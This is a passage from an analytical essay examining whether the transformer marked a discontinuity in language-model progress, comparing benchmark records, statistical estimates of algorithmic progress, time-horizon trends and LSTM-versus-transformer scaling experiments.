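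Later models that set records on WikiText-103 often used only the original training text, even though GPT-2 had shown that outside text could help. *Generalization through Memorization*, which reports a record perplexity of 15.79 in November 2019, compares its model only with others trained this way. *GNN-LM* lowered the record to 14.8 in October 2021. From Transformer-XL to GNN-LM, perplexity fell by about 7 percent a year, compared with 18 percent a year in the fifteen months before the first transformer record. On this dataset, the transformer looks like a one-time improvement followed by slower progress. But if the transformer's main benefit was that developers could train it on far more text, a benchmark with a fixed training text is poorly suited to detecting a lasting acceleration.

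## Statistical estimates from hundreds of published models

Benchmark records cover only the best model at a given time. Most published models never set a record, but their scores are still informative if we also know how large the models were. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) pools data from hundreds of models to estimate how much of the improvement in language models came from methods and how much from scale.

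The dataset contains over 400 models with scores on Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103, mostly from about 200 papers. For 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, it includes the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training data size needed for the analysis. The main analysis uses at most three models per paper, because including many near-identical models would make the results look more certain than they are.

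### Separating better methods from bigger models

The starting point is the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which describes models built in the same way. A model from 2022 will usually beat one from 2014 with the same number of parameters (N) and amount of training data (D), because methods improved in between. Ho and colleagues handle this by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date Y:

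effective N = N × e^(a × (Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(b × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress to be estimated. For instance, if effective data doubled every year, a 2016 model trained on 100 million words would be equivalent to a 2014 model trained on 400 million.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. In the version they chose, A and B differ between benchmarks, while the exponents and the rates of progress are the same for all. It omits E, which the data were too noisy to estimate reliably. It explains about 91 percent of the variation in scores left out of the fit.

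Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if one doubled every 24 months and the other every 12, effective compute would double every 8. The estimated doubling time is 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3, which means the compute needed to reach a given perplexity fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

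Ho and colleagues extrapolate progress at about this rate to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023. They did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They estimate that the compute developers actually used grew about a millionfold over the same period, so scale contributed more than methods did.

### The transformer's compute-equivalent gain

Ho and colleagues measure the value of a single innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Suppose that an LSTM needs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach a perplexity of 30 and a transformer needs 10¹⁸. The transformer's gain is then 8. To reach a perplexity of 20, the LSTM might need 3 × 10²⁰ operations and the transformer 10¹⁹, a gain of 30. A single figure for the gain is therefore valid at only one level of performance, unless the two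 methods improve with compute at the same rate.

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain by adding a term to their formula. It multiplies the predicted cross-entropy of the 103 transformers in the data by a constant and leaves the predictions for the 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, unchanged. The best fit was a 4.6 percent reduction in cross-entropy, which would lower a perplexity of 33 to about 28. In the fitted formula, doubling the compute reduces cross-entropy by only about 1.6 percent, so an older design would need 7.2 times as much compute to make up the difference, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

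A 7.2-fold gain equals about two years of progress (interval 1.2 to 3.9 years) at one halving every 8.4 months. The transformer was therefore a major advance, but its gain is well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

The interval is wide because small differences in error correspond to large differences in compute. On WikiText-103, the smaller Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 24.0, against 33.0 for a quasi-recurrent network of the same size, which is a 9 percent reduction in cross-entropy. That is twice the average reduction that Ho and colleagues found, and on their curve it would correspond to a compute gain of roughly 50. The two models also differed in training, so 50 isn't a better estimate than 7.2, but the estimate can change greatly depending on which models are compared.

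A much higher figure is also in circulation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the change from LSTMs to transformers. Neither version of the paper gives that as its own estimate. The later version, which Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, has somewhat different numbers from the preprint:

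| | Preprint (95% intervals) | NeurIPS version (90% intervals) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in error from the transformer | 4.6% (3.0 to 7.0) | 5.4% (3.8 to 6.9) |
| Compute-equivalent gain at 10²⁵ operations | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 (4.3 to 34.5) |
| Compute-equivalent gain at 10²² operations | 6.6 (3.2 to 28.2) | 8.4 (4.2 to 19.5) |
| Halving time of required compute, preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |

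The change from 4.6 to 5.4 percent accounts for nearly all of the rise from 7.2 to 9.6. The later intervals are narrower partly because they are 90 percent intervals. The conclusion of the NeurIPS version still gives the preprint's range of 3 to 46.

The 60 probably comes from a result that both versions quote. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. But that comparison includes three years of other improvements, which would account for a factor of about 20 if the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. It also concerns translation, which Ho and colleagues did not study.

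### Why the formula would smooth over a jump

The formula assumes that efficiency grows steadily over time. If every improvement of the decade had arrived on one day in 2017, the fit would still produce a steady rate, but with larger errors.

To look for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues estimated separate rates of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 split made a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. The transformer does not fit this timing, because the first one of GPT-2's general type in their data, Baevski and Auli's, dates from September 2018, and a split at the start of 2018 makes little difference. The data before 2017 are also sparse, so the earlier rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues see no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they say their test could easily miss a smaller one. If progress before 2017 was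 slower, the transformer's gain would equal more than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

The same assumption makes one of their results on GPT-2 less informative than it looks. They divided the improvement between pairs of models among four causes using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Between Baevski and Auli's transformer and GPT-2, they attributed 95 percent of the improvement to more parameters and more data, and 5 percent to better methods. But their formula estimates the contribution of better methods only from publication dates, and these two models are five months apart. Even if OpenAI had made a major technical discovery in that time, little of the improvement would have been attributed to it.

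The formula also counts better training data as a better method, because it includes the amount of data but not its quality. And it treats model size as independent of architecture. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their figure could be too low if the transformer made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively, because the formula would attribute the resulting improvement to scale.

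Another problem is that the quality of developers' methods may affect how much compute and data they choose to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains that this can bias estimates in either direction. If developers with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes some of the methods' gains to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If better methods let developers use less data, the formula overstates it. Whitfill finds both plausible. In simulations with true progress of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between method quality and data use was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

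One piece of evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overstate the rate of progress. Controlled experiments put the exponent on data, β, at around 0.37, while their estimate is around 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent that is nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the gap could have other causes. Ho and colleagues attribute it to the size of the models in their data. Leaving out E could also contribute, because a curve that levels off towards a floor looks shallower when the formula has no floor, although they report that including E barely changes the halving time. The 7.2 figure for the transformer could be too high for the same reason, because if extra compute reduces error faster than the formula implies, an older design would need less of it to catch up.

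### Newer estimates of the usual pace

Even a precise figure for the transformer's effect would have to be compared with the normal pace of progress, and recent estimates of that pace vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 tests instead of perplexity. It gives each model one capability number and each test one difficulty number. The predicted score depends on the gap between the two and follows an S-shaped curve, so it changes little with capability when a test is far too easy or far too hard. This puts 179 models on one scale even though no single test suits them all.

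They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe, to see how much capability improves with extra compute. They attributed any improvement beyond that to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. But the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 family gives a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The estimate is ninefold for the models with the best methods of their time, rather than the most capable models.

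Patel and Han (2026) trained models themselves and found a much slower pace in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a publicly known model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained the recipes on the different collections, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give about 44-fold, so the two gains overlap when measured in compute.

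Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is lower than the roughly threefold annual gain usually cited from Ho and colleagues' work. Some innovations only help in large models or with long contexts, and their tests measure different things than perplexity does. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make larger training runs possible, which an efficiency figure measured at a fixed small scale leaves out.

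A 7.2-fold gain is worth a very different number of years depending on which of these rates we take as normal:

| Source of the rate | Efficiency gain per year | A 7.2-fold gain in years |
|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1.1 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, preprint | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Patel and Han, recipe and data together | 1.57 | 4.4 |
| Patel and Han, recipe only | 1.24 | 9.2 |

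The last row comes close to AI Impacts' threshold and is arguably the fairest comparison, since an architecture is part of the recipe. But it combines a gain estimated for very large models with a rate measured on small ones. Patel and Han's rates also describe the years after GPT-2, while a discontinuity is defined by the rate of progress before the jump.

Patel and Han found that the choice of training text made a large difference at a fixed budget. Their 2019 starting point was the GPT-2 recipe with OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's WebText. The Pile, a later and larger collection, gave worse results, which they think is because much of it, such as legal opinions and computer code, has little to do with their tests. Some of GPT-2's advantage over earlier models may therefore have come from choosing web pages that Reddit users had approved. Epoch AI, the research group behind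 much of this work, now also suggests that most "algorithmic" progress may have come from better data.

### Trend lines that begin with GPT-2

People who argue that AI progress has been smooth often point to a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software. The original chart, published in March 2025, started with GPT-2 and showed the horizon doubling about every seven months.

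METR (2026) revised the estimates in January with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In a November 2026 update, METR put it at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. The long-run line is therefore less straight than it first appeared. Its early part also relies on older figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest in January because they would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

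None of this can establish whether GPT-2 was a jump. Measuring a discontinuity requires the last value before the new model and the rate of progress up to then, and a series that starts with GPT-2 has neither. The chart from 2019 onwards would look the same whether horizons had been doubling every 196 days since 2010 and GPT-2 landed exactly on the line, or they had been stuck near zero for a decade until GPT-2 raised them a hundredfold and steady doubling began. We could identify GPT-2 as a temporary outlier if it stood far above the line through later models, but a lasting jump would raise all the later points too.

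Adding older models to the chart would be difficult. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that to cover models as weak as GPT-2, METR had to include very simple tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. At a doubling time of 196 days, a model from June 2017 would have about a ninth of GPT-2's horizon. If GPT-2's horizon were two seconds, the older model's would be under a quarter of a second, and hardly any software task is that short.

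Other recent series have the same gap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from the observation that time horizons and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes an analysis of 809 models that begins in 2022. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* calls GPT-2 arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 the next major leap, but it plots perplexity only from GPT-3.5 onward.

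OpenAI's figures contain a break that can be tested because there are several models on each side of it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines and found that log perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. To run the same test on GPT-2, we would need LSTMs and transformers from before 2019, scored on the same text as GPT-2 and its successors.

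## Training experiments that compare LSTMs with transformers

Researchers can make up for gaps in the historical record by training LSTMs and transformers on the same text under similar conditions. OpenAI did this twice between 2018 and 2020, both times as a side experiment. In November 2025, a group based mostly at MIT published measurements of how the transformer's advantage changes with compute.

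### Early evidence, 2017 to 2020

When OpenAI's researchers built GPT-1 in 2018, they trained a single-layer LSTM with 2,048 units in the same way as GPT-1's 12-layer transformer. They pre-trained both models to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then briefly trained them on each of eight language tasks. They also tried the transformer without pre-training.

| | Average of eight tasks | Judging grammar | Sentence similarity | Logical inference | Sentiment | Paraphrase |
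|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.7 | 45.4 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 91.3 | 82.3 |
| LSTM | 69.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 73.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| Transformer without pre-training | 59.9 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 75.7 | 84.0 | 79.4 |

Replacing the transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score by 5.6 points, and the LSTM did better only at recognising paraphrases. Skipping pre-training lowered the average by 14.8 points, so pre-training mattered more than the architecture. Some of the 5.6-point drop may be due to size, because the LSTM was much smaller. Its 2,048-unit layer had between 23 and 34 million parameters, depending on the length of the word vectors, while the transformer's layers had about 85 million in total.

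A single comparison like this doesn't show whether the gap would be the same for larger models. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, gave a reason to think it might be. They trained LSTMs on between 0.1 and 40 percent of the One Billion Word dataset and looked for the best model size at each step. The cross-entropy fell smoothly in proportion to the amount of text raised to the power −0.066, so each doubling of the text cut it by about 4.4 percent. Four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5 percent worse than two-layer ones but improved at the same rate, as did recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure.

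Hestness and colleagues found the same pattern in speech recognition, and concluded that better designs lower the error curve without making it steeper. If so, a new architecture has the same effect as multiplying the training data by a fixed factor, at every scale. With an exponent of 0.066, a design with 5 percent less error gives the same improvement as 2.2 times as much training text, whether the developer starts with a million words or a trillion. But all the language models they tested were recurrent, and the sentences in One Billion Word are shuffled, so a design that was better at using long passages had no advantage.

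LSTMs were weak on long passages. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) tested how a strong LSTM of the time responded to changes in the preceding text. Cutting that text to the last 150 tokens on Penn Treebank, or the last 250 on WikiText-2, raised perplexity by only 1 percent, so the LSTM's effective context was about 200 tokens. Shuffling or reversing everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect on its predictions. Replacing those distant words with random text made the predictions worse, so the LSTM did use them, apparently as a rough guide to the topic.

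Changing the LSTM's size, or the number of tokens over which training traced errors back, altered its perplexity but not this pattern. Still, Khandelwal and colleagues used training sets of at most 2.1 million tokens, and an LSTM trained on more text might make more use of distant context. Dai and colleagues' estimate that an LSTM used 400 words of context on the much larger WikiText-103 supports this possibility.

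Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, compared LSTMs and transformers of many sizes when data was not a limit. They trained both on an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text, with 23 billion tokens, and gave both a context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens early in the context as well as transformers with the same number of parameters, but they predicted later tokens less well. Both kinds of network do about the same amount of arithmetic per parameter for each token, so this was also roughly a comparison at equal compute.

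Kaplan and colleagues did not convert the difference into a compute-equivalent gain, but their result suggests why the gain might grow. A small model has a lot to learn about neighbouring words, and an LSTM can learn this as well as a transformer can. Once a model predicts short-range patterns well, more of its remaining errors depend on text further back.

### LSTMs and transformers from 10¹⁶ operations upward

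Gundlach and colleagues set out to measure that growth, and have revised their results since the first version. They trained three families of models: LSTMs, modern transformers, and transformers with four parts changed back to approximate the 2017 design. All the models used GPT-2's vocabulary and trained on C4, a public collection of web text. Each trained on 40 tokens per parameter, in sequences of 128 tokens.

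The LSTMs had one layer, and most of their settings came from a 2017 study by Gábor Melis and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues' main change was to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. With plenty of web text, dropout made the results worse. An LSTM of width 64 reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it. For each model family, the researchers separately tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They tried eight learning rates in short runs at each of eleven widths, then fitted a formula for how the best rate changes with size.

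To compare the families, they first estimated the lowest possible loss, the E of the scaling law, at about 1.9. (Losses here are cross-entropies per token in natural logarithms.) They subtracted this floor, kept the best result that each family achieved at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ operations upward, and fitted a power law:

loss − 1.9 = A ÷ C^α

C is training compute, A sets the height of the curve and α its steepness.

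| | Parameters | A | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.6 to 20.5 million | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (a perplexity of about 200 per token), and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4 (a perplexity of about 80).

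### Why the gain grows with compute

The growth follows from the difference in exponents. Write the LSTM's loss above the floor as A ÷ C^p and the transformer's as B ÷ C^q. If an LSTM uses compute C and a transformer matches it with f times less, then f is the compute-equivalent gain and

A ÷ C^p = B ÷ (C/f)^q

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale, as Hestness and colleagues expected. If q is larger than p, the gain keeps growing. With the fitted values for the LSTM and the modern transformer, 1 − 0.067/0.093 is 0.28, and

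f(C) = 0.00024 × C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9. The formula gives the following values, of which only the first row is within the range of the LSTM experiments:

| Compute | LSTM perplexity | Transformer perplexity at the same compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 193 | 110 | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 79 | 42 | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 41 | 22 | 94 |
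| 10²² | 25 | 15 | 340 |

At equal compute, the transformer's perplexity is 43 to 48 percent lower than the LSTM's in every row, so on a chart of perplexity the transformer would look like a single step of constant size. But the compute-equivalent gain grows almost fiftyfold over the same range, because the LSTM has diminishing returns and needs ever more compute to make up the same difference in perplexity.

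Gundlach and colleagues also estimate the gain for particular years. They estimate that a typical notable model took 1.3 × 10²² operations to train in 2023 and assume that this figure had grown 4.1-fold a year, which implies about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ in 2017. These figures are for the transformer, and an LSTM would have needed far more compute to match it. The gain is proportional to C^(q/p − 1), where C is the transformer's compute, or C^0.33 for the 2017-style transformer. For 2017, they estimate about a 77-fold gain.

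Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the 2017-style transformer has a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM at the 2023 compute budget. This figure includes an adjustment for how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models, but DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow equally fast. Gundlach and colleagues assume that early transformers followed the older advice, which would have made them use 3.7 times as much compute as necessary at the 2023 budget. Without the adjustment, the estimated advantage would be about 1,300-fold. The adjustment makes almost no difference at the 2017 budget.

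### Transformers of 2017 and today

The two transformer families have nearly the same exponent, 0.089 and 0.093. The modern version differs from the 2017-style one in its activation function (the step that makes each layer's calculation non-linear), how it rescales numbers between layers, how it marks word order, and how the learning rate declines during training. Multiplying the gains measured for each change separately gives a 3.55-fold gain, but the changes together produced only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that putting one old part into a modern network makes the old part look worse than it was, because the other parts were not designed to work with it.

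By the same formula, the small difference in exponents would make the modern transformer's advantage over the 2017-style one grow 1.8-fold between 10¹⁶ and 10²² operations, while its advantage over the LSTM would grow 48-fold. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, also had little effect on the slope, although the widely used Adam optimiser was 1.67 times as efficient as a simpler one.

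If these fits are right, the transformer changed the slope, and later refinements hardly added to that change. The fits also give no reason to think that GPT-2, which kept most of GPT-1's design, began a steeper curve.

### Estimates from speech and translation

Speech models show a similar difference. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of voice commands to home devices. They too subtracted an error floor, the same for both designs, and fitted exponents of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Halving the remaining error took 64 times as much compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer. LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the transformer's steeper curve would put it ahead in larger models.

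Putting these exponents into the formula for f(C) gives C^0.15, so a tenfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by 1.4, compared with 1.9 for text. We shouldn't expect the same number, since the kind of data affects the exponents. But Droppo and Elibol, working independently with different data and a different measure of error, also found that the transformer improves faster with scale.

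In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) class the transformer as a "compute-dependent" advance, one whose benefits appear mainly in large training runs, and estimate its gain at 20- to 50-fold. That estimate comes from the translation results in the original 2017 transformer paper, not from their own training experiments, which varied the parts of small GPT-style models. Its closeness to Gundlach and colleagues' figures of 29 and 77 therefore means very little.

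In that paper, the smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations and an ensemble of convolutional networks used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of 23. The larger transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and another convolutional ensemble used 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 52. Convolutional networks process text through fixed windows and are not LSTMs, so neither ratio compares a transformer with an LSTM. Combining several models also takes a lot more compute for a small gain in accuracy, which makes the transformer look more efficient than it would against a single model. Sanderson and colleagues describe the first pair as English-to-French results, but 7.7 × 10¹⁹ is the ensemble's compute for English to German.

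### How reliable the estimates are

The 77-fold and 352-fold figures depend on long extrapolation. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The LSTM's slope therefore comes from about a tenfold range of compute, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 estimate requires extending the line beyond that range by a factor of more than 100,000. The 29-fold figure also seems to need some extrapolation, because the fitted curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

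Over such distances, small errors in the exponents cause very large errors in the estimated gain. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075 instead of 0.067, with the same loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the last row of the table above would show a gain of about 100 instead of 340. Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate of the total gain from all innovations by 2023 is 3,360-fold. When they changed the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. If the other innovations' contribution stays the same, the transformer's ranges from about 50 to 3,800. Changing the assumed floor of 1.9 had much less effect.

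Revisions to the study have changed its estimates by less than that. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay, quotes gains of 6 at about 10¹⁵ operations, 28 at 10¹⁷ and 91 at the 2017 budget from an earlier version. But both versions use the same general approach, so any weakness in the LSTM baseline could affect both.

The LSTM's fitted slope may reflect the widening of its vocabulary table more than it reflects recurrence. The largest LSTM had word vectors of length 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257, so the table of word vectors held 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, and the recurrent layer held only 1.2 million. In the largest transformer, the layers held about 16 million of 29 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left word vectors out of their parameter counts because including them obscured the trend.

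Using a single layer makes sense at this size. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse and improved more slowly. To support their choice, they cite Droppo and Elibol's rule for speech models of one layer for every 256 units of width. That rule gives one or two layers at a width of 384, but eight at 2,048. A developer with a 2023 budget is unlikely to have built a one-layer LSTM, so the extrapolated line may describe a worse network than LSTM researchers could have made.

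The LSTMs may also have been less well tuned than the transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas the transformer settings draw on years of experience across the field. They acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's slope. On WikiText-103, where specialists had tuned the recurrent models, the smaller Transformer-XL had 27 percent lower perplexity than a recurrent network of the same size. In the fitted curves, the gap is at least 43 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the WikiText-103 models trained repeatedly on a fixed text and used different amounts of compute, but the difference would fit with Gundlach and colleagues' LSTMs being weaker than the best of their time.

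The length of the training sequences could bias the result either way. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind transformers on the later tokens of a long context, so 128-token sequences may hide much of the advantage a transformer would have with GPT-2's 1,024. But training traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could learn from all 128.

The comparison also leaves out recurrent networks with attention, which translation researchers had been using since 2014, so the step from a plain LSTM to a transformer combines more than one invention. Gundlach and colleagues excluded later recurrent designs too, one of which reaches a lower loss than transformers with the same compute, according to *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025). They counted operations rather than hours, so their figures don't include the time that the transformer saves through parallel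 training.

The evidence that transformers have an advantage over LSTMs is stronger than the evidence for how large it is. Most of the evidence fits an advantage at small scales of between a few times and a few tens of times, and the speech experiments support the idea that the advantage grows with scale. The figure of 352 is better treated as an illustration of what the fitted slopes imply.

### A sudden invention with a gradual effect

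The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, which makes it hard to classify simply as a jump or not. The change was sudden in that a developer could switch from an LSTM to a transformer and move to a steeper curve at once, but most of the benefit came only as budgets increased. The number of years of progress the transformer represents therefore depends on the budget at which we measure it. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.7-fold a year, a 7.9-fold gain equals 2.1 years of progress, a 77-fold gain equals 4.4 years and a 352-fold gain equals 5.9 years.

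Choosing a normal rate of progress is also a problem, because some of the steady progress since 2017 may be the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers with the same design and rising computing budgets. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Forethought calculates from the earlier version's figures that efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as budgets rose, but would have improved only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

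Without the gains that depend on scale, the normal rate of progress looks much slower and the transformer much more exceptional. The other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues count together give a 2.6-fold gain by 2023, or about 17 percent a year since 2017. At that pace, a 77-fold gain would take 27 years, well above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But the relevant rate is how fast LSTMs were improving before 2017, which an experiment with a single LSTM recipe can't show.

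A smooth trend after 2017 is weak evidence against a sudden change in method, because a single switch to a steeper scaling curve produces steady gains for years if compute budgets rise steadily. The switch would also have been hard to recognise at the time. A researcher who compared the two designs at 10¹⁶ operations in 2017 would have measured about a sevenfold gain, and would have needed a much larger experiment to discover that the gain grows with scale.

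## Whether recurrent networks could have gone as far

If nobody had invented the transformer, progress might have levelled off because of the LSTM's shallow scaling curve, or researchers might have fixed whatever was holding recurrent networks back. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI scaling, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued about this in 2021. Later experiments have settled part of the disagreement.

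### The disagreement in 2021

Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, and he didn't count the change from LSTMs to transformers as a counterexample because its measured effect was not that big. He said he would be surprised by an invention that made the difference between not scaling and scaling. Branwen thought the transformer was such an invention. He said almost nobody had seen an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters because LSTMs scaled poorly, and that in Kaplan and colleagues' graph they seemed to be performing poorly beyond that size.

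Branwen doubted that anyone could train a recurrent network the size of GPT-3. In his alternative history, OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 and gets little for it, and the field carries on with small models. He thought we could observe this outcome in practice, since no better recurrent network had appeared to continue the trend.

Christiano replied that the outcome depends on what researchers would have tried instead and how well it would have worked, which we can't learn from history. He also asked what was missing from Branwen's imagined world. Researchers had been combining attention with LSTMs since 2014, so a world without attention is much less plausible than one where nobody happened to build a network mainly out of attention. He did think transformers were a big deal.

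Their evidence was thin. Branwen extrapolated Droppo and Elibol's speech results to GPT-3's training compute and got only about a sixfold advantage for the transformer, which is closer to Christiano's view. He considered this a lower bound because the speech models had almost reached the lowest possible error. Kaplan and colleagues' results were also open to interpretation. Another commentator concluded from them that LSTMs might well behave like GPT-2 if they had far more data and compute.

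### How large recurrent networks were

Recurrent networks had passed 100 million parameters long before 2021. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) reports that the LSTM that set the One Billion Word record in February 2016 had 1.04 billion. But 820 million of these were in the output layer, which needed a separate vector for each of the 793,471 words in the vocabulary. Another 72 million turned the input words into vectors, which leaves about 150 million for the LSTM itself.

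The total parameter count is a poor measure of how powerful such a network is. Three of the smaller LSTMs in the same study had 820 or 830 million parameters, yet their perplexity fell from 54.1 to 43.7 as the recurrent layer grew from 512 units to 2,048.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) went much further in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, training models with up to 137 billion parameters. They placed a "mixture of experts", a set of up to thousands of small networks, between two LSTM layers. A gating network selected a few experts for each word, and only four in the language models that had 4,096. The total number of parameters could therefore grow greatly while the arithmetic per word stayed the same.

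| Model on One Billion Word | Parameters, without word vectors and output layer | Used per word | Perplexity after 10 passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM of 2016 | 151 million | 151 million | 34.7 |
| Mixture of experts, low budget | 4,303 million | 8.9 million | 34.1 |
| Mixture of experts, medium budget | 4,313 million | 33.8 million | 31.3 |
| Mixture of experts, high budget | 4,371 million | 142.7 million | 28.0 |

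OpenAI's own large recurrent network of the time was smaller. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM on a little over 82 million Amazon product reviews, which came to 38 billion bytes. The network had about 82 million parameters and used nearly all of them at every step.

So Branwen's figure is wrong by a factor of more than a thousand for total parameters, but it is not far off for parameters used per word, which reached about 150 million in these networks.

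They had not obviously stalled at that size, though. Jozefowicz and colleagues found large LSTMs relatively easy to train, and their best models were the largest that would fit in a GPU's memory. In the mixture-of-experts results, the first fourfold increase in arithmetic per word cut perplexity by 8 percent and the second by 11 percent. But all of these results come from shuffled single sentences, which don't test the LSTM's main weakness, its poor use of distant text. The results therefore can't rule out the stall that Branwen saw in Kaplan and colleagues' graph, where the models had a context of 1,024 tokens.

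The experts were ordinary feed-forward networks rather than recurrent ones, so once the LSTM layer below had finished a passage, they could process all its words together. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that experts inside the recurrent step would be more powerful, but those experts would have had to process each passage one word at a time. Nearly all the extra parameters therefore went into the part of the network that could run in parallel.

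### Why sequential training is slow

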